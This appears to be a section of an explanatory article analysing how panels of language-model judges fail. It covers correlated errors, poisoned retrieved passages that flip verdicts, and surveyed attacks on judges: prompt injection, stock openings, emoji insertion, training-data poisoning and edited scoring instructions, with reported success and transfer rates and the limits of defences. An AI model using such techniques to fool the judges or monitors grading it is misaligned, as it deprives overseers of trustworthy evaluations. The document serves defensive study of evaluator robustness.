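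In one example, one judge scored an answer 0.50 for epistemic harm, which includes promoting pseudoscience, but the panel's median was 0.20. The researchers write that the system tolerates one or two unreliable judges for each kind of harm. But as with any median, changing one score can flip a close verdict. If the scores are 0.30, 0.35, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.50, raising the lowest to 0.90 moves the median from 0.38 to 0.45, and the answer is rated critical.

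Each of the five judges scores each of the seven kinds of harm in a separate call, so each verdict depends on 35 calls. Three corrupted calls about the same kind of harm are enough to flag any harmless answer. These are 9% of the calls, but they come from 60% of the judges. Clearing an answer that all five judges had flagged for all seven kinds would take 21 corrupted calls.

### Judges that fail together

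A high breakdown point is useful only if most judges remain uncorrupted, but judges often fail on the same items. Acharya and colleagues checked whether each judge's scores fell close to the reference scores, and found that these results had an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.53 between pairs of judges, depending on the benchmark and on how close the scores had to be.

For an average correlation γ, the effective number of independent judges is

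N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)γ).

Three judges with correlations in this range are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/γ, or about two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly found that its nine judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39, were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

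To see how correlation affects a majority vote, suppose each judge fails 10% of the time. On half of the items, all judges succeed or fail together, and on the other half they fail independently, so the correlation between any two judges' failures is 0.5.

| Judges | Majority fails, independent judges | Majority fails, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
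| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

With correlated judges, the failure rate can't fall below 5% however many the operator adds.

Acharya and colleagues extend their upper bound to correlated judges, but the extended bound holds with a probability of only 1 − 1/(β²N_eff). Since β is less than 1/2, this is positive only if N_eff exceeds 4. With a correlation of 0.45, N_eff never exceeds 2.2, so the extended bound gives no guarantee for a panel of any size. The proofs also don't cover panels whose judges discuss the case before scoring it.

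### Five judges and one poisoned passage

These correlations come from ordinary errors, but judges that retrieve documents can also fail together because they read the same ones. Suppose five judges read the same ten passages and one passage is poisoned. If that passage misleads every model that reads it, the vote changes from 5–0 for the correct verdict to 0–5. The panel's breakdown point is 3/5 when counted in judges but 1/10 when counted in passages.

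If the operator gives each judge a different pair of passages, the poisoned passage reaches only one of the five judges, and the vote is 4–1 for the correct verdict. To flip the verdict, the attacker must poison passages in three different pairs. This raises the breakdown point to 3/10, the same as for RobustRAG with groups of two. If the operator forms the pairs at random, three poisoned passages land in different pairs two-thirds of the time.

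Two passages may not contain enough evidence for a good verdict, so an operator might let the judges' passages overlap. Five judges form ten different pairs, so each of the ten passages can go to a different pair. They also form ten different groups of three, so each passage could instead go to a different group of three. The table assumes that the clean vote is 5–0 and that a poisoned passage misleads every judge that reads it.

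| Judges reading each passage | Passages per judge | Poisoned passages needed to flip the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 |

If at least three of the five judges read each passage, the panel has the same breakdown point as when all five read every passage. Judges who read different passages may also disagree without an attack, since even harmless passages changed some guardrails' verdicts.

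Using different models helps if a poisoned passage misleads only some of them. Suppose all five judges read the passage and it misleads each one independently with the same probability.

| Chance of misleading one judge | Chance of misleading a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

A panel whose judges share a context is safer than a single judge only against passages that mislead a judge less than half the time. If the five judges read separate pairs, one poisoned passage cannot flip the verdict as long as at least three of the other four judges are right.

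### Prompt injection and other attacks on judges

An operator can divide passages among judges, but every judge must read the response it is grading. An attacker who writes that response can therefore reach the whole panel. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works on language-model judges and reviewed 45. The table gives the main results for attacks on judges. The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies define success differently.

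| Attack | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Injected text, optimised by computer | Judges chose the attacker's response 89–99% of the time |
| Injected text, found by evolutionary search | Succeeded up to 73.8% of the time |
| Short phrases that work on many responses | Succeeded up to about 70% of the time |
| Punctuation or a stock opening in place of an answer | Judges accepted it as correct up to 80–90% of the time |
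| Emojis inserted into unsafe text | Detection fell by 12% on average, and from 71.9% to 3.5% for one judge |
| Poisoned training data, 1% of the total | The attacker's score tripled |
| Edited scoring instructions | Accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness |

Some of these attacks also work on models the attacker didn't target. Injected text optimised on Llama 3 8B succeeded 79% of the time against GPT-4 and 88% against Claude 3 Sonnet. Edits to scoring instructions also transferred between judges from three developers. The edits barely affected benchmark results, and independent evaluators rated the edited instructions higher than the originals. Judges on a panel usually share the same scoring instructions, so using different models may not help against such edits.

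In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences. Their strongest attack, which combined several kinds of injected text, had a 94.6% success rate when judges scored responses individually. But any unjustified rise in the score counted as a success, even if it was too small to change a verdict. When judges compared a poor response with a good reference answer, they failed to choose the reference 51.1% of the time, a figure that includes mistakes they would have made without an attack.

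Comparisons failed most often on summaries of code (74%) and of text (70%), and least often on reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge (28% to 31%). The mathematics figure is an average across models whose rates ranged from 7% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60% for Mistral 7B.

The defences that stopped most attacks also disrupted normal grading. Splitting the text into unusual tokens cut attack success from about 60% to 17% but preserved only 30% of the judges' normal performance. Using another language model to detect attacks cut success to 27% but let through only two-thirds of harmless responses. Marking the response with delimiters left normal grading almost intact but didn't reduce attack success.

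### Committees of different models

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested majority votes among different models as a defence against the evolutionary search in the table above. An attack succeeded if it changed a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. Against Gemma 3 4B alone, 73.8% of attacks succeeded. Individual filters cut this rate to between 58% and 68%, and all the filters together cut it to 42%. Committees of five and seven models lowered it further.

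| Models in committee | Measured attack success | Predicted, 30% transfer | Predicted, 50% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.4% | 37.6% | 55.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% | 25.7% | 50.7% |
| 7 | 19.3% | 18.9% | 48.4% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if its members err independently and each is right more than half the time. The theorem doesn't explain the improvement here, because Gemma 3 4B withstood the attack only 26% of the time. Maloyan suggests that text tailored to one model often fails to fool the others.

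The table's predictions come from a simple model of this explanation, in which the attack fools Gemma 73.8% of the time and, when it does, also fools each other member independently with a fixed probability, the transfer rate. A rate of 30% fits the measurements closely. But Maloyan measured transfer rates of 50% to 63% between open models, and at 50% a committee of seven would still fail almost half the time. The committees may have included models that were harder to fool, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In Maloyan's preliminary tests, committees from a single model family gave much less protection, as expected if attacks transfer more often within a family.

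An attacker who knows the committee's members could instead search for text that fools most of them at once. When Maloyan aimed the attack at five models one at a time, it succeeded 43% to 74% of the time, with an average of 59%. If a single text could fool each model that often, independently of the others, it would fool a majority of the five 66% of the time, which is more often than it would fool the average member.
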